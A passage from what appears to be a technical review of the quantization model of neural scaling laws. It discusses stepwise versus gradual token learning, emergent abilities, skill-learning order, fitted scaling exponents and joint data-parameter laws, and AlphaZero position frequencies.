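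The table below compares learning times for an infinite list of subtasks. In the row for hidden directions, p_k is the loss reduction from direction k.

| Setting | Learning time of subtask k | Exponent for steps (α_S) | Value for α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization model and solvable model | p_k^(−1) | α/(α+1) | 0.29 |
| Measured times on 500 subtasks | p_k^(−0.81) | α/(0.81 · (α+1)) | 0.35 |
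| Resource model with W = 0 | p_k^(−1/(α+1)) | α | 0.40 |
| Hidden directions, fixed learning rate | p_k^(−1/2) | 2α/(α+1) | 0.57 |

Learning times can also depart from 1/p_k in the other direction. Zou and colleagues measured a power of about 2, which would lower the exponent for α = 0.4 to 0.14. The exponent for training steps can thus vary about fourfold with the task and the optimiser, even when the frequencies are known exactly.

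### Gradual progress behind a flat loss

A network can make steady internal progress while its loss stays flat. In Ren and colleagues' task, the overlap with a hidden direction grows throughout the plateau, but it is too small to affect the loss. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) had found the same pattern in sparse parity. According to the summary of that work in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (Naidu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a measure based on the network's weights improved continuously, even before its answers measurably improved. This gradual progress is a serious objection to the idea that a network either has a quantum or lacks it.

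Naidu and colleagues looked for intermediate results inside transformers trained on ten algorithmic tasks, such as binary addition, multiplication and graph search. In six of the tasks, the best loss for a given amount of compute changed little over a wide range of compute and then fell rapidly. For some of the tasks, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers or regressions trained to predict a particular quantity from a model's activations. For addition, one such quantity was the carry, the bit passed from one column to the next.

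The probes could decode some of these quantities before the loss dropped. Naidu and colleagues call these "quiet features", and use "loud features" for those that appeared during or after the drop. In 16-bit addition, for instance, the probes could decode the carry bits for the early columns while the loss was still on its plateau.

A probe can find information that the model does not use, so they also removed features from the activations and measured the loss. As a control, they removed a random direction instead.

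| Task and removed feature | Normal loss | Feature removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit addition, carry | 0.0000000008 | 0.031 | 0.0000000008 |
| 16-bit multiplication, carry | 0.012 | 0.066 | 0.012 |
| Breadth-first search, queue of points to visit | 0.001 | 0.128 | 0.005 |
| 16-bit addition, next bit of the first number | 0.0000000008 | 0.0000000007 | 0.0000000009 |

Removing the carry or the queue did substantial damage. Removing the next bit of the first number had no effect in 16-bit addition but raised the loss to 0.79 in 32-bit addition. The addition models had very low loss without any intervention, so they had already solved the task. The results therefore show that a model that has solved addition uses the carry, but not that the early form of the carry caused the later drop in loss. Many quiet features also became harder to read after the drop, possibly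 because the models had switched to another representation.

Defenders of the quantization model can reply that it describes the loss, which does change suddenly on these tasks. Gradual preparation does not alter the derivation of the scaling law, provided that the time until the drop depends on frequency in the assumed way. This reply works better as a defense of the scaling law than of the definition of a quantum as an indivisible module. Addition requires carries in many columns, and the models learned these at different times. If each carry is a quantum, a network can learn a quantum that barely reduces the loss at first. The theory ranks quanta by how much they reduce the loss, so it does not explain why a network would learn such a piece early.

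### Subtasks that depend on other subtasks

In multitask sparse parity, solving one subtask doesn't help with another. But many real skills build on simpler ones, and this dependence can make a network learn skills in sequence even when they are equally frequent. Liu and colleagues also observed the Domino effect in sparse parity when one task was composed of others. A network doesn't always learn the prerequisite first, though. Naidu and colleagues found pairs of features that emerged together even though the standard algorithm computes one from the other.

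Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, studied how subtasks depend on one another, using a compositional version of multitask sparse parity. Several control bits can be active at once, and the answer is the parity of all the task bits used by any active subtask. If two active subtasks each use three bits and share none, the answer depends on six bits. There are about 1.2 billion ways to choose six positions out of 100, roughly 7,400 times as many as there are to choose three. But a network that can already solve both subtasks separately only has to combine their answers.

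They found that a network sometimes has to train on a broad range of subtasks to learn a particular composite one. The simple subtasks act as a curriculum, which greatly speeds up learning of the subtasks that build on them. If use frequency alone determined when a network learns a subtask, removing the simple inputs would make it learn the composite subtasks sooner, since they would appear more often. Instead, learning them can take much longer because the network no longer learns the parts.

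## Do language models learn individual tokens in steps?

Because the subtasks in natural text are unknown, researchers can follow the loss on one token in one document instead. If the token depends on a single quantum, this loss should drop once and stay level before and after.

### Sharp and gradual curves in the Pythia models

Michaud and colleagues looked for step-like learning of individual tokens in 2023 in seven Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, excluding embeddings. The models had trained on about 300 billion tokens from The Pile, a large open collection of text, and the roughly 10 million test tokens came from the same collection. The loss on some tokens dropped at one model size and changed little at the others, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes.

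The histogram of Pythia losses also lacks the two peaks seen on multitask sparse parity, one for unsolved subtasks and one for solved ones. This counts against the simplest version of the theory, in which every quantum lowers the loss from the same b to the same a. But it is compatible with discrete learning in general, because a and b can differ from token to token, and a histogram that mixes many pairs of values need not have two peaks.

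Michaud and colleagues suggest that the curves are gradual because most tokens are polygenic, meaning that several quanta help predict each one. Suppose a recipe continues "Melt the" with "butter". Grammar makes a noun likely, knowledge of cooking makes a food likely, and the list of ingredients above makes butter likely. If models acquire these three quanta at different sizes, the loss on "butter" might fall from 10 bits to 6, then to 3, then to 1. With more quanta and smaller drops, the curve would look smooth.

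This explanation could make the theory impossible to refute. A token's loss could fall from 5 bits to 1 because the network learned one quantum that lowers it by 4 bits, or forty that lower it by 0.1 bits each, and forty small drops look the same as gradual learning. Gradual curves would then never count against the theory, even though sharp curves would support it. One test is to look for drops shared across tokens, since a quantum should help on many tokens and their losses should fall together when the network learns it. Finding these drops requires separating the contributions to each token's loss, which the method POLCA attempts to do.

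Sharp curves are ambiguous too. The seven models span a 340-fold range of sizes, so each is on average 2.6 times as large as the one before. A loss that falls steadily between two sizes would look the same as one that drops suddenly between them. Chance can also produce an apparent drop, because there was only one training run per size. If this happened on one token in 10,000, a search through 10 million tokens would find 1,000 convincing examples.

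### Repeating the test with other random seeds

In a January 2026 essay, *On neural scaling and the quanta hypothesis*, Michaud tested whether such drops were real. He chose tokens on which the loss appeared to drop at model sizes just above the Pythia model with 160 million parameters. He looked at models trained from other random seeds, which determine chance elements of training such as the starting parameters. These models often made partial progress on the same tokens.

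Some improvement was likely whichever theory is right. The tokens were chosen because one model did badly on them, which favours tokens where its loss was high partly by chance, and models trained with other seeds would tend to do better on those. The partial progress is more informative, because if each of these tokens depended on a single all-or-nothing quantum, every model should have had either a high loss or a low one on it.

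Many more seeds at each size would make this a better test. Suppose that the loss on a token is 6 bits before a model learns the quantum and 1 bit afterwards. The two views could then predict the same average at every size but a different spread between seeds:

| Average loss over seeds | If learning is all-or-nothing | If learning is gradual |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 bits | 90% of seeds near 6 bits, 10% near 1 bit | All seeds near 5.5 bits |
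| 3.5 bits | 50% near 6 bits, 50% near 1 bit | All seeds near 3.5 bits |
| 1.5 bits | 10% near 6 bits, 90% near 1 bit | All seeds near 1.5 bits |

The middle row gives the clearest comparison, because at the other sizes most seeds have similar losses under either view.

Polygenic tokens would be harder to judge. A token that depends on four quanta could have up to 16 losses, one for each combination of quanta a model might have. If models always learn the four in the same order, only five are possible. A few well-separated clusters of losses would therefore support both discreteness and a fixed order. But a token with dozens of quanta would look gradual however many seeds the researchers trained.

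### Steps during training

Comparing versions of one model saved during training avoids the large gaps between model sizes. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code. They argue that the power law in the average loss comes from differences in when the model learns each token, rather than from the training process as a whole or from separate power laws for individual tokens.

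They fitted an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, to the loss on each token:

ℓ(t) ≈ ℓ_after + Δ · [1 − 1/(1 + e^(−λ(t − τ)))]

Here t is training time and ℓ_after is the final level of the loss. Δ is the size of the drop, λ is its sharpness, and τ is its midpoint, called the token's learning time. (This τ is different from the threshold number of examples in the quantization model.) The loss takes about 4.4/λ to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its total change. Δ can be negative, because the loss on some tokens rises during training.

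The slope of each curve forms a pulse around the token's learning time. Averaging the pulses after lining up their midpoints gives a shared pulse, g. If p(τ) is the distribution of learning times, the rate at which the average loss falls is approximately

−dL/dt ≈ ∫ p(τ) · g(t − τ) dτ

They replaced every token's pulse with the same average pulse and kept only the differences in timing. The result closely matched the measured rate. The learning times approximately followed a power law, with many tokens learned early and progressively fewer later.

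They also repeated the analysis with data and model size in place of training time. They trained a 290-million-parameter model 50 times on 1 to 35 billion tokens, then trained 60 models with roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens each. The same reconstruction worked in both cases. It also worked for a 19-million-parameter model under four combinations of training data and tokeniser (the program that divides text into tokens), where it accounted for 95.5 to 98.8 per cent of the variation in how fast the loss fell.

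These figures show that the reconstruction is accurate, but not that learning is sudden. If every token followed the same gradual power law, all tokens would have the same learning time, the shared pulse would be as wide as the whole curve, and a reconstruction from the measured losses would still be exact. The evidence for steps therefore depends on the pulses being narrow compared with the spread of learning times.

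Noise could also create narrow pulses. A sigmoid fitted to a noisy, slowly falling curve will put a drop somewhere, and lining up many such drops will produce a clear average pulse. To check this, Wang and colleagues trained the model twice more with different seeds. In the examples they present, the same token's loss dropped at a similar time and in a similar way in all three runs, which is hard to explain by noise. But they selected these examples, and they chose the 50 further curves for their strong signal. They do not report what share of tokens in real text has a clear step, and they did not compare the sigmoid with a gradual curve token by token. They released the losses for a million tokens, so other researchers could make this comparison.

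Their seed comparison does not necessarily conflict with Michaud's. They compared when the loss dropped during training runs of one model size, while he began with apparent drops between model sizes. The loss on a token could fall at a similar time in every run and still end at a somewhat different level in each.

### From learning times to the scaling law

The distribution of learning times connects abrupt drops in loss on single tokens to the scaling exponent. If the reducible loss after S training steps is proportional to S^(−α_S), it falls at a rate proportional to S^(−(1+α_S)). When all drops are about equally large and narrow, the number of tokens learned per training step must also be proportional to S^(−(1+α_S)). With α_S = 1/3, a model that has trained ten times as long learns about 1/22 as many tokens per step.

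The quantization model gives such a distribution if learning time is proportional to 1/p_k. Wang and colleagues measure the distribution instead of deriving it from use frequencies, but they suggest that it arises because language has patterns at many levels, with more possible patterns at each higher level and fewer uses of each one. Suppose each level has twice as many patterns as the level below, and each pattern is a quarter as frequent and takes four times as long to learn. The share of tokens that depend on a level then halves from one level to the next, so training four times as long halves the share of tokens still to be learned. This gives an exponent of 1/2.

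In their explanation, a token becomes easy to predict only once the model has learned every pattern the token depends on, so its loss could drop in one step when the model learns the last one. For the polygenic tokens that Michaud and colleagues describe, by contrast, each quantum lowers the loss separately. A token whose loss drops sharply may therefore still depend on several quanta. Learning inside the network may also have been gradual before the drop, since networks on synthetic tasks can make gradual internal progress while the loss stays flat.

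Several measurements fit the idea that models learn common patterns first. Frequent tokens were learned earlier than rare ones. Tokens from books, papers and general web pages were learned early, and code was learned last. Tokens that needed a longer context were also learned later, as Cagnetta and colleagues' theory of growing usable context would predict. In that theory, the loss on a token could drop once the usable context is long enough to include an important earlier word.

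The pulse widths are harder to reconcile with one discrete account, the solvable model of Nam and colleagues. In that model, a subtask learned ten times later also takes ten times as long to go from 5 to 95 per cent. Wang and colleagues found similar pulses for tokens learned early and late. Unless noise or the spacing of saved models caused this similarity, it fits better with the Domino model, in which the network spends about the same time on each subtask.

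### Changing when a model learns

Wang and colleagues also ran controlled experiments on modular arithmetic, in which a transformer evaluated expressions of length 1 to 10. When all lengths were equally common, the average loss fell almost in a straight line instead of following a power law. The model still learned short expressions first, so how often each length appeared could not explain this order. A defender of the quantization model could reply that long expressions also use the basic operations, so those operations are the most frequently used quanta.

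They then trained a second model on data in which frequency was inversely proportional to the square of the length. Length 1 made up about 65 per cent of these examples and length 10 only about 0.6 per cent. Both models learned 5,955 of the test examples within the observed period, and the orders in which they learned them had a correlation of 0.87. The orders agreed less closely on examples learned late. The large change in frequencies left most of the order intact, so difficulty must matter as well as frequency.

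Frequency still affected how soon the model learned. In another experiment, the researchers resumed training from three saved versions of the model. They raised the share of training data made up of examples the model would normally learn next by 10 percentage points, and cut the share of examples it had already learned by the same amount. Training then reached a target loss 2.3 to 5.6 times as fast. Loss on individual examples dropped earlier, but not noticeably more sharply.

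The gain was much smaller on real text. The researchers gave more weight to documents with many tokens whose learning times were between training steps 2,000 and 3,800. This made the validation loss fall 11 per cent faster, so learning times have some practical use. But the method could also work if learning were gradual, because it needs only an estimate of when the loss on a document will fall most.

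### Sudden scores from smooth changes

Sudden improvements on tests are more familiar than sudden changes on single tokens, but they can occur without sudden learning. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many reported jumps come from the scoring method. The same model outputs can appear to improve suddenly under one score and smoothly under another.

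For example, suppose that five models of increasing size answer a question with two options, and that each gives the more probable option as its answer:

| Model | Probability of the right answer | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1.32 bits | 0 |
| B | 0.45 | 1.15 bits | 0 |
| C | 0.49 | 1.03 bits | 0 |
| D | 0.51 | 0.97 bits | 1 |
| E | 0.55 | 0.86 bits | 1 |

The score flips between C and D, although this is the smallest change in probability in the table. The total score on a long test would jump only if many questions flipped at about the same model size. Otherwise, the total would change gradually.

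Tests that require several correct tokens in a row can exaggerate progress in another way. Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, measured how often the correct token is among a model's k most probable choices. They call this share RBP_k. For 24 models from four families, it followed the law

−log RBP_k ∝ N^(−c)

where N is the number of parameters without embeddings and c is a positive exponent. The law held well for values of k from 1 to 100, but broke down when k came close to the size of the vocabulary. For Pythia models on Wikipedia text, c was 0.079 for k = 1 and 0.196 for k = 100. The exponent for cross-entropy on the same text was 0.087.

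Yue and colleagues then assume that a model's chance of success is the same at every position and independent of its success at the others. The probability of getting m tokens in a row right is therefore (RBP_k)^m. A model that gets each token right 70 per cent of the time has only a 0.08 per cent chance of getting 20 in a row right. The chance is 12 per cent at 90 per cent per token, and 36 per cent at 95 per cent. Steady improvement per token can thus lead to a long period of near-total failure followed by visible success.

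They conclude that this explains sudden abilities, and that longer sequences make the change sharper. The second claim does not hold on the logarithmic axis that researchers normally use for model size. Combining the two formulas gives a success probability of

exp(−C · m · N^(−c))

where C is a constant. Changing m moves this curve to the left or right without altering its shape. For any m, going from 10 to 90 per cent success requires increasing N by a factor of about 22^(1/c). With c = 1, this is 22 times as many parameters. With the measured value of 0.079, it is about 10^17 times as many. The average improvement on ordinary text is therefore much too slow to explain a sudden ability. The explanation could work for a task on which accuracy per token improves far faster than average, but something would still have to explain that fast improvement.

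The smooth law also does not show that individual tokens improve smoothly. Each value of RBP_k is an average over at least 500,000 tokens. This average would rise just as smoothly if the correct answer on each token moved suddenly into the top k, as long as this happened at different model sizes for different tokens. The results of Yue and colleagues are therefore compatible with those of Wang and colleagues.

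### Smooth losses can also hide a change

Defenders of emergence have a reply to the argument about scoring, which comes from multiple-choice tasks. As models grow, the probabilities of the right and wrong options can first rise together, and separate only later. A small model may give most of its probability to text that is not an option at all. A somewhat larger one recognises that it should choose an option but cannot tell which is right. The following example has one right option and three wrong ones:

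| Model | Right option | Each wrong option | Loss on the right option | Right option's share of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.01 | 6.64 bits | 25% |
| B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 3.32 bits | 25% |
| C | 0.24 | 0.24 | 2.06 bits | 25% |
| D | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.51 bits | 74% |

The loss improves throughout, but only model D can distinguish the right answer from the wrong ones. The improvement before model D comes entirely from learning the format. A smooth improvement in the loss on the answer is therefore poor evidence that the ability to find the answer develops smoothly.

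A better measure would be the logarithm of the ratio of the right option's probability to the wrong option's. In the table, this is zero for the first three models and about 3.1 bits for the fourth. The measure changes continuously with the probabilities, so it does not create a jump as a right-or-wrong score does. If it still rose abruptly across closely spaced model sizes, the scoring method could not be the cause. A gradual rise would support the explanation given by Schaeffer and his co-authors.

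### Do different models learn skills in the same order?

The quantization model also predicts that networks learn quanta in a fixed order, whether or not they learn each one suddenly. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea, which they call the implicit curriculum hypothesis, in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* Under this hypothesis, different models acquire skills in a similar order, and they usually learn component skills before the skills that combine them.

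The study used 91 tasks, of which 53 were simple and 38 combined simple ones. One simple task was to turn "run" into "running", and one composite task was to turn it into "RUNNING". The study tested models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, at about 20 points during training. It counted a skill as having emerged when accuracy on its task first passed a fixed threshold.

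Copying emerged early in all the models, followed by tasks such as changing letters to capitals. Changing word forms, translation and many of the composite tasks emerged later. With a threshold of 80 per cent, the rank correlation between the order in which tasks emerged in two models ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 across 45 pairs of models and averaged 0.81. A correlation of 1 means the order was the same, and 0 means there was no relation.

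Model size seems to have affected the order at least as much as the training data did. Amber and Crystal, two 7-billion-parameter models trained on very different mixtures of text and code, had a correlation of 0.87. Two models from the OLMo-2 family, with 1 billion and 13 billion parameters, had a correlation of only 0.72, while the 1-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.92 with a Pythia model of similar size. This is some evidence against the quantization model, in which the order depends on the training data and not on model size.

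Composite skills emerged no earlier than their parts in 54 of 76 cases, or 71 per cent. In 19 cases the composite skill emerged before one of its two parts, and in 3 it emerged before both. If the three tasks had emerged in random order, the composite one would have come last a third of the time and first a third of the time. The results therefore support dependence between skills, although a composite task can also come last because it is harder.

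Agreement between models fell substantially when the researchers defined emergence by a fraction of each model's own best accuracy instead of a fixed threshold. Liu and colleagues argue that a weak model can reach its own relative threshold without being able to do the task. This is reasonable, but easier tasks would pass the fixed threshold of 80 per cent first even if accuracy rose gradually on all tasks at once. Tasks that a model never learned also shared the last place in its order, which can raise the correlation between models that fail on the same tasks. The study therefore supports a common order of difficulty more strongly than a sequence of separate learning events.

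Liu and colleagues also found that tasks with similar internal representations tend to improve at similar times. For each task, they extracted a vector from the model's activations while it answered correctly. They predicted the accuracy curve of a composite task from the curves of tasks with similar vectors. The predictions accounted for 68 to 84 per cent of the variation, depending on the model, with average errors of 7 to 20 percentage points. When they used only the curves of simple tasks, the average error rose by 13.5 points. Learning to combine skills seems to follow its own time course, which a list of independent quanta would not include.

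### The weak quanta hypothesis

In his 2026 essay, Michaud describes a weak version of the quanta hypothesis, in which networks learn only some subtasks discretely. Induction heads are already good evidence for this version. It also allows for gradual progress on many tokens without requiring a large number of hidden quanta to explain it.

The weak version explains less about scaling. Suppose that the reducible loss has a discrete part and a gradual part, each with its own power law:

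L − L∞ = A · N^(−α) + B · N^(−c)

If α is 0.5 and c is 0.1, a hundredfold increase in parameters divides the discrete part by 10 but the gradual part by only 1.6. The gradual part eventually determines the scaling exponent, even though the network still learns some skills suddenly. To predict the exponent, the weak version would need to specify which subtasks are discrete and how much of the loss they account for at each model size.

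## Do measured scaling exponents match the theory?

The weak version of the hypothesis does not specify the exponents, but the full quantization model predicts that α_D = α_N/(1 + α_N). Researchers can test this prediction with two published exponents, without identifying any quanta.

### Published exponents

The Chinchilla study fitted its parameter and data exponents together, with a formula that adds two power laws to a floor:

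L(N, D) = L∞ + A/N^(α_N) + B/D^(α_D)

In 2024, Besiroglu and co-authors recovered data points from a plot in the Chinchilla paper and found that the published constants for its scaling formula fitted them poorly. When they refitted the formula, they got a similar parameter exponent but a much larger data exponent. The table below compares both fits with the exponents from Kaplan and colleagues and those for the Pythia models.

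| Source | α_N | Predicted exponent | Measured exponent | What increased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 | Size of a fixed dataset |
| Chinchilla, original fit | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 | Tokens, each seen about once |
| Chinchilla, re-fit | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.37 | Tokens, each seen about once |
| Pythia | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.037 to 0.06 | Training steps within a run |

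Only the original Chinchilla fit comes close to the prediction, and that match disappears in the re-fit. The theory also requires the data exponent to be smaller than the parameter exponent, but it isn't in Kaplan and colleagues' results or in the re-fit. Small differences between exponents can have large effects. Halving the loss takes about 18,000 times as much data with an exponent of 0.071, but about 1,500 times as much with 0.095.

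Some of these comparisons are unfair. The theory's data exponent describes a network that trains repeatedly on a fixed dataset until it has learned all it can. Kaplan and colleagues came closest to this case, because they trained a large model on datasets of different sizes and stopped when the test loss no longer improved. In the Chinchilla study, more data also meant more training steps, so the speed of learning may have determined the exponent. The quantization model predicts the same exponent for steps as for data only if the time to learn a quantum is proportional to 1/p_k, which was not quite true even on multitask sparse parity. If networks learned quanta at a constant rate, α_S would equal α_N, and the re-fitted values of 0.35 and 0.37 would nearly match this prediction.

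The Pythia comparison is the least fair because its step exponents come from checkpoints saved partway through training, before the learning rate had fallen to its final value. A model trained with a schedule designed for that number of steps would probably have reached a lower loss.

Another problem with the Pythia exponents and those of Kaplan and colleagues is that they come from fits without a floor. If the floor makes up a share f of the total loss, leaving it out gives an exponent roughly 1 − f times the one from a fit that includes it. This share can differ between the parameter curve and the data curve, so correcting for the floor could change which exponent is larger.

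Small exponents also make it hard to distinguish the theories. For α_N = 0.076, the quantization model predicts a data exponent of 0.071, while the manifold and kernel theories, in which the two exponents are equal, predict 0.076. Measurement errors can easily exceed this difference. For α_N = 0.35, the predictions are 0.26 and 0.35, and the re-fitted data exponent of 0.37 is much closer to 0.35. Both re-fitted exponents are also close to the universal value of 1/3 that Liu and Gore proposed.

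The equation also implies how to divide a computing budget, which is roughly proportional to N · D, between parameters and data. The loss is lowest when the network's capacity for quanta grows at the same rate as the number of quanta the data allow it to learn. N should then grow in proportion to D^(1/(1+α)), and therefore to the budget raised to the power 1/(2+α). For α = 0.34, a hundredfold increase in the budget calls for about 7 times the parameters and 14 times the data. The Chinchilla study recommended increasing both at about the same rate, or about tenfold each.

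The theory could explain the re-fit if the size of quanta grew with rank k as k^c. This would require α to be about 0.59 and c about 0.68. The 400th quantum would then be about 2.6 times as large as the 100th, not far from the ratio of 3.4 implied by Zou and colleagues' experiments. But with both α and c adjustable, the theory can match any pair of exponents in which the data exponent is below 1.

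### Combining parameters and data

Exponents for one resource at a time do not show how parameters and data interact. In the quantization model, a network learns as many quanta as the tighter of two limits allows: n_N = N/C for parameters, and n_D, which is proportional to D^(1/(1+α)), for data. Its reducible loss is therefore the larger of two power laws:

L − L∞ = max(A · N^(−α), B · D^(−α/(1+α)))

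This formula assumes the threshold τ is the same for networks of every size, so it doesn't account for larger networks learning more from the same data.

The additive Chinchilla formula lets extra parameters reduce the loss at any dataset size. But it also implies that moving from one dataset size to a larger one reduces the loss by the same amount for every network, because the term containing the parameter count N doesn't depend on dataset size. This is implausible for a very small network, which has little capacity to learn more from a larger dataset.

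Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, used the quanta picture to derive a joint law without either problem. They replaced the strict minimum with a sum of reciprocals:

1/n = 1/n_N + 1/n_D

Suppose that a network has room for 400 quanta and enough data for 100. It then learns 80 quanta under this rule. With room for 1,600 it learns 94, and with unlimited room it learns 100. Since the reducible loss is proportional to n^(−α), the joint law is

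L(N, U) = L∞ + (A/N + B/U^(1/(1+α)))^α

Here U is the number of unique tokens, because repeating a text adds no new examples of rare quanta. The law keeps both exponents of the quantization model, α when data are unlimited and α/(1+α) when parameters are unlimited. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that many other joint laws would also keep both exponents, and that they chose the sum of reciprocals for convenience.

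They call this the Quanta law and also propose a more flexible version, SoftQ, with an extra constant ρ:

L(N, U) = L∞ + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

The constant ρ controls how sharply the tighter limit takes over. Setting ρ = 1 gives the Quanta law, and a very large ρ gives the strict maximum. Setting ρ = α gives the additive Chinchilla formula, except that the theory's equation links its two exponents.

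### Training on a limited supply of text

To compare the laws, Xu and colleagues trained networks of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100, 200, 300 or 400 million unique tokens of web text. For each of the 20 combinations, they looked for the best number of passes over the data, learning rate and weight decay (a setting that pulls the weights towards zero during training). They did not limit computation. The best runs made 16 to 64 passes, and most used much stronger weight decay than usual.

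Tuning reversed the effect of size on loss. After a single pass over 100 million tokens, larger networks tended to do worse, with a loss of 4.87 nats for the smallest and 5.30 for the largest. After tuning, the loss fell with size, from 3.62 to 3.34. The joint laws therefore describe the best results the researchers could obtain, and would have been different with a poor training method.

Extra data helped large networks more than small ones. According to the fitted SoftQ law, increasing the data from 100 million to 400 million tokens lowers the loss by 0.26 nats for the smallest network and 0.44 for the largest. The fitted Chinchilla formula gives a reduction of 0.35 nats for both.

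Xu and colleagues also tested a law for repeated data that Muennighoff and co-authors proposed in 2023. It keeps the additive form but replaces the parameters and data with effective amounts, which level off as the network becomes too large for its data or the data is repeated more often. The table below gives each law's root-mean-square error in nats. For the prediction column, Xu and colleagues fitted the laws to runs with up to 300 million tokens and predicted the losses at 400 million. The last column shows fits to separate experiments by Kim and co-authors.

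| Law | Fitted constants | Fit to all 20 runs | Prediction at 400 million tokens | Fit to Kim and co-authors' runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Muennighoff | 7 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Quanta | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

SoftQ was the most accurate in every comparison. Its error is about as small as random variation between runs allows. For the largest network with 100 million tokens, the loss in one run differed from the average over five random seeds by 0.007. The Quanta law did better than the Chinchilla formula even though it has one fewer constant, so extra flexibility cannot explain its advantage.

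The comparison is less fair to the Muennighoff law. Xu and colleagues first fitted the Chinchilla constants, then held them fixed while fitting the two constants for repetition and excess parameters. In this fit, unlimited repetition helps only as much as 2.4 per cent more data, even though all of the best runs made at least 16 passes. Fitting all seven constants together might have given a better result.

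The choice of law affects estimates of how much a training method helps. Xu and colleagues used SoftQ to evaluate masked-input regularisation, which also trains the network on text with some tokens hidden at random. They estimated that, with 300 million tokens, the method was equivalent to having 1.28 times as much data. Estimates from the other three laws ranged from 1.17 to 1.55.

### Good predictions with uncertain exponents

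The SoftQ law assumes the theory's link between the exponents, so its accuracy does not confirm that link. Xu and colleagues could have tested the link by fitting a version with a free data exponent, but they did not.

The fitted values of α also vary too much to measure use frequencies. SoftQ gives 0.14 on Xu and colleagues' runs and 0.59 on Kim and colleagues' runs, although both groups used text from the same web collection. These values would mean that use frequencies fall as k^(−1.14) for the first and k^(−1.59) for the second. The fitted floors also differ, at 0.31 and 2.44 nats, and a lower floor goes with a smaller exponent.

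A floor of 0.31 nats per token is probably too low. The floor of 0.59 bits per byte in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* would be about 1.6 nats per token, assuming four bytes per token. When Xu and colleagues left out the runs with 400 million tokens, the fitted floor fell almost to zero, yet SoftQ still predicted the omitted runs well. Their networks span only a 20-fold range of sizes and their datasets a fourfold range, so very different floors and exponents can produce nearly the same curves. The parameter exponent also depends on the form of the law, since the additive Chinchilla formula gives 0.52 on the same 20 runs for which SoftQ gives 0.14.

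These results support the idea that parameters and data limit a shared quantity, n, instead of each adding a separate loss. But n could be something other than a number of discrete quanta, such as the number of regions into which a network divides a data manifold, or the number of kernel modes it has mostly captured. In either case, improvement would be gradual. The quantization model also does not explain the fitted values of ρ, which were 0.80 on one set of runs and 1.45 on the other.

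### Position frequencies in board games

With board games, researchers can test the theory outside language and count how often each situation occurs. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, studied AlphaZero, a program that learns games by playing against itself. It uses a neural network to evaluate positions and a search to choose moves. They had already shown that playing strength increases as a power of network size. In the 2024 study, they used board positions in place of quanta.

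In Connect Four and Pentago, position frequencies followed Zipf's law, with exponents of about 0.8 to 1.0. The way games branch can explain this. If every position allows b moves and players choose at random, there are b^t possible positions after t moves, each with probability b^(−t), so a position's frequency is roughly proportional to one over its rank. The rules of real games and the choices of trained players smooth the steps in this curve and slightly change its exponent.

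The origin of the power law in these games is known, but its exponent does not fit the quantization model. In that model, the frequencies at which quanta are used follow a power law with exponent α_N + 1. The games' Zipf exponents of 0.8 to 1.0 would make α_N zero or negative, even though larger networks played better. Positions are therefore at best a rough substitute for quanta.

Neumann and Gros also changed the temperature, a setting that controls how often the program plays moves other than the one its search rates highest. At low temperatures, the frequencies of rarer positions fell more steeply with rank. The exponent for playing strength also changed, but the two did not have the linear relation that the quantization model predicts. They argue that the change in frequencies caused the change in the exponent, because move quality declined only at higher temperatures. However, they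 changed the temperature after training, so it affected which positions came up in play but could not affect the order in which the networks had learned them.

Losses on individual positions are more informative. Neumann and Gros checked the networks' evaluations against an exact Connect Four solver. The networks were generally more accurate on frequent positions than on rare ones, even though frequent positions tend to come earlier in the game and take the solver much longer. Frequency seems to matter more than difficulty in this case, unlike in Wang and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, where a large change in frequencies left the learning order mostly unchanged. But the loss rose smoothly with frequency rank, while the quantization model predicts a sudden rise after the last quantum learned. Neumann and Gros suggest that the rise is smooth because positions are not independent quanta.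 Gradual learning would also produce a smooth rise.

In Oware and Checkers, playing strength increased with network size up to a point and then decreased, which is called inverse scaling. Players in both games remove pieces from the board, so many different games end in the same few positions, and some late positions are among the most frequent. In Oware, these create a bump in the frequency curve after about rank 100, where the share of late positions jumps from zero to more than 80 per cent. Larger Oware networks evaluated late positions better than smaller ones did, but early positions worse. This weakens their play, because a search can easily find good moves near the end of a game but relies on accurate evaluations near the start.

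The quantization model can explain why small networks did poorly on late positions, which are mostly further down the frequency ranking. But it assumes that a larger network keeps all the quanta of a smaller one, so it cannot explain why large networks did worse on early positions. The largest Oware network's loss on early positions fell at first and then rose again during training, which suggests that the network lost some of what it had learned. Neumann and Gros propose that this loss of learning occurs because the value of an early position keeps changing as the program improves, while the value of a late position is nearly fixed. If so, the problem may not arise in ordinary language-model training, where the correct next token in a text stays the same.

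The link between frequency curves and inverse scaling is only a correlation across four games, and the unusual frequencies are hard to see in the Checkers curve. Neumann and Gros note that removing late turns from the training data does not solve the problem in Oware, so the high frequency of late positions is probably not the only cause.

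## Grouping examples by gradients and loss changes

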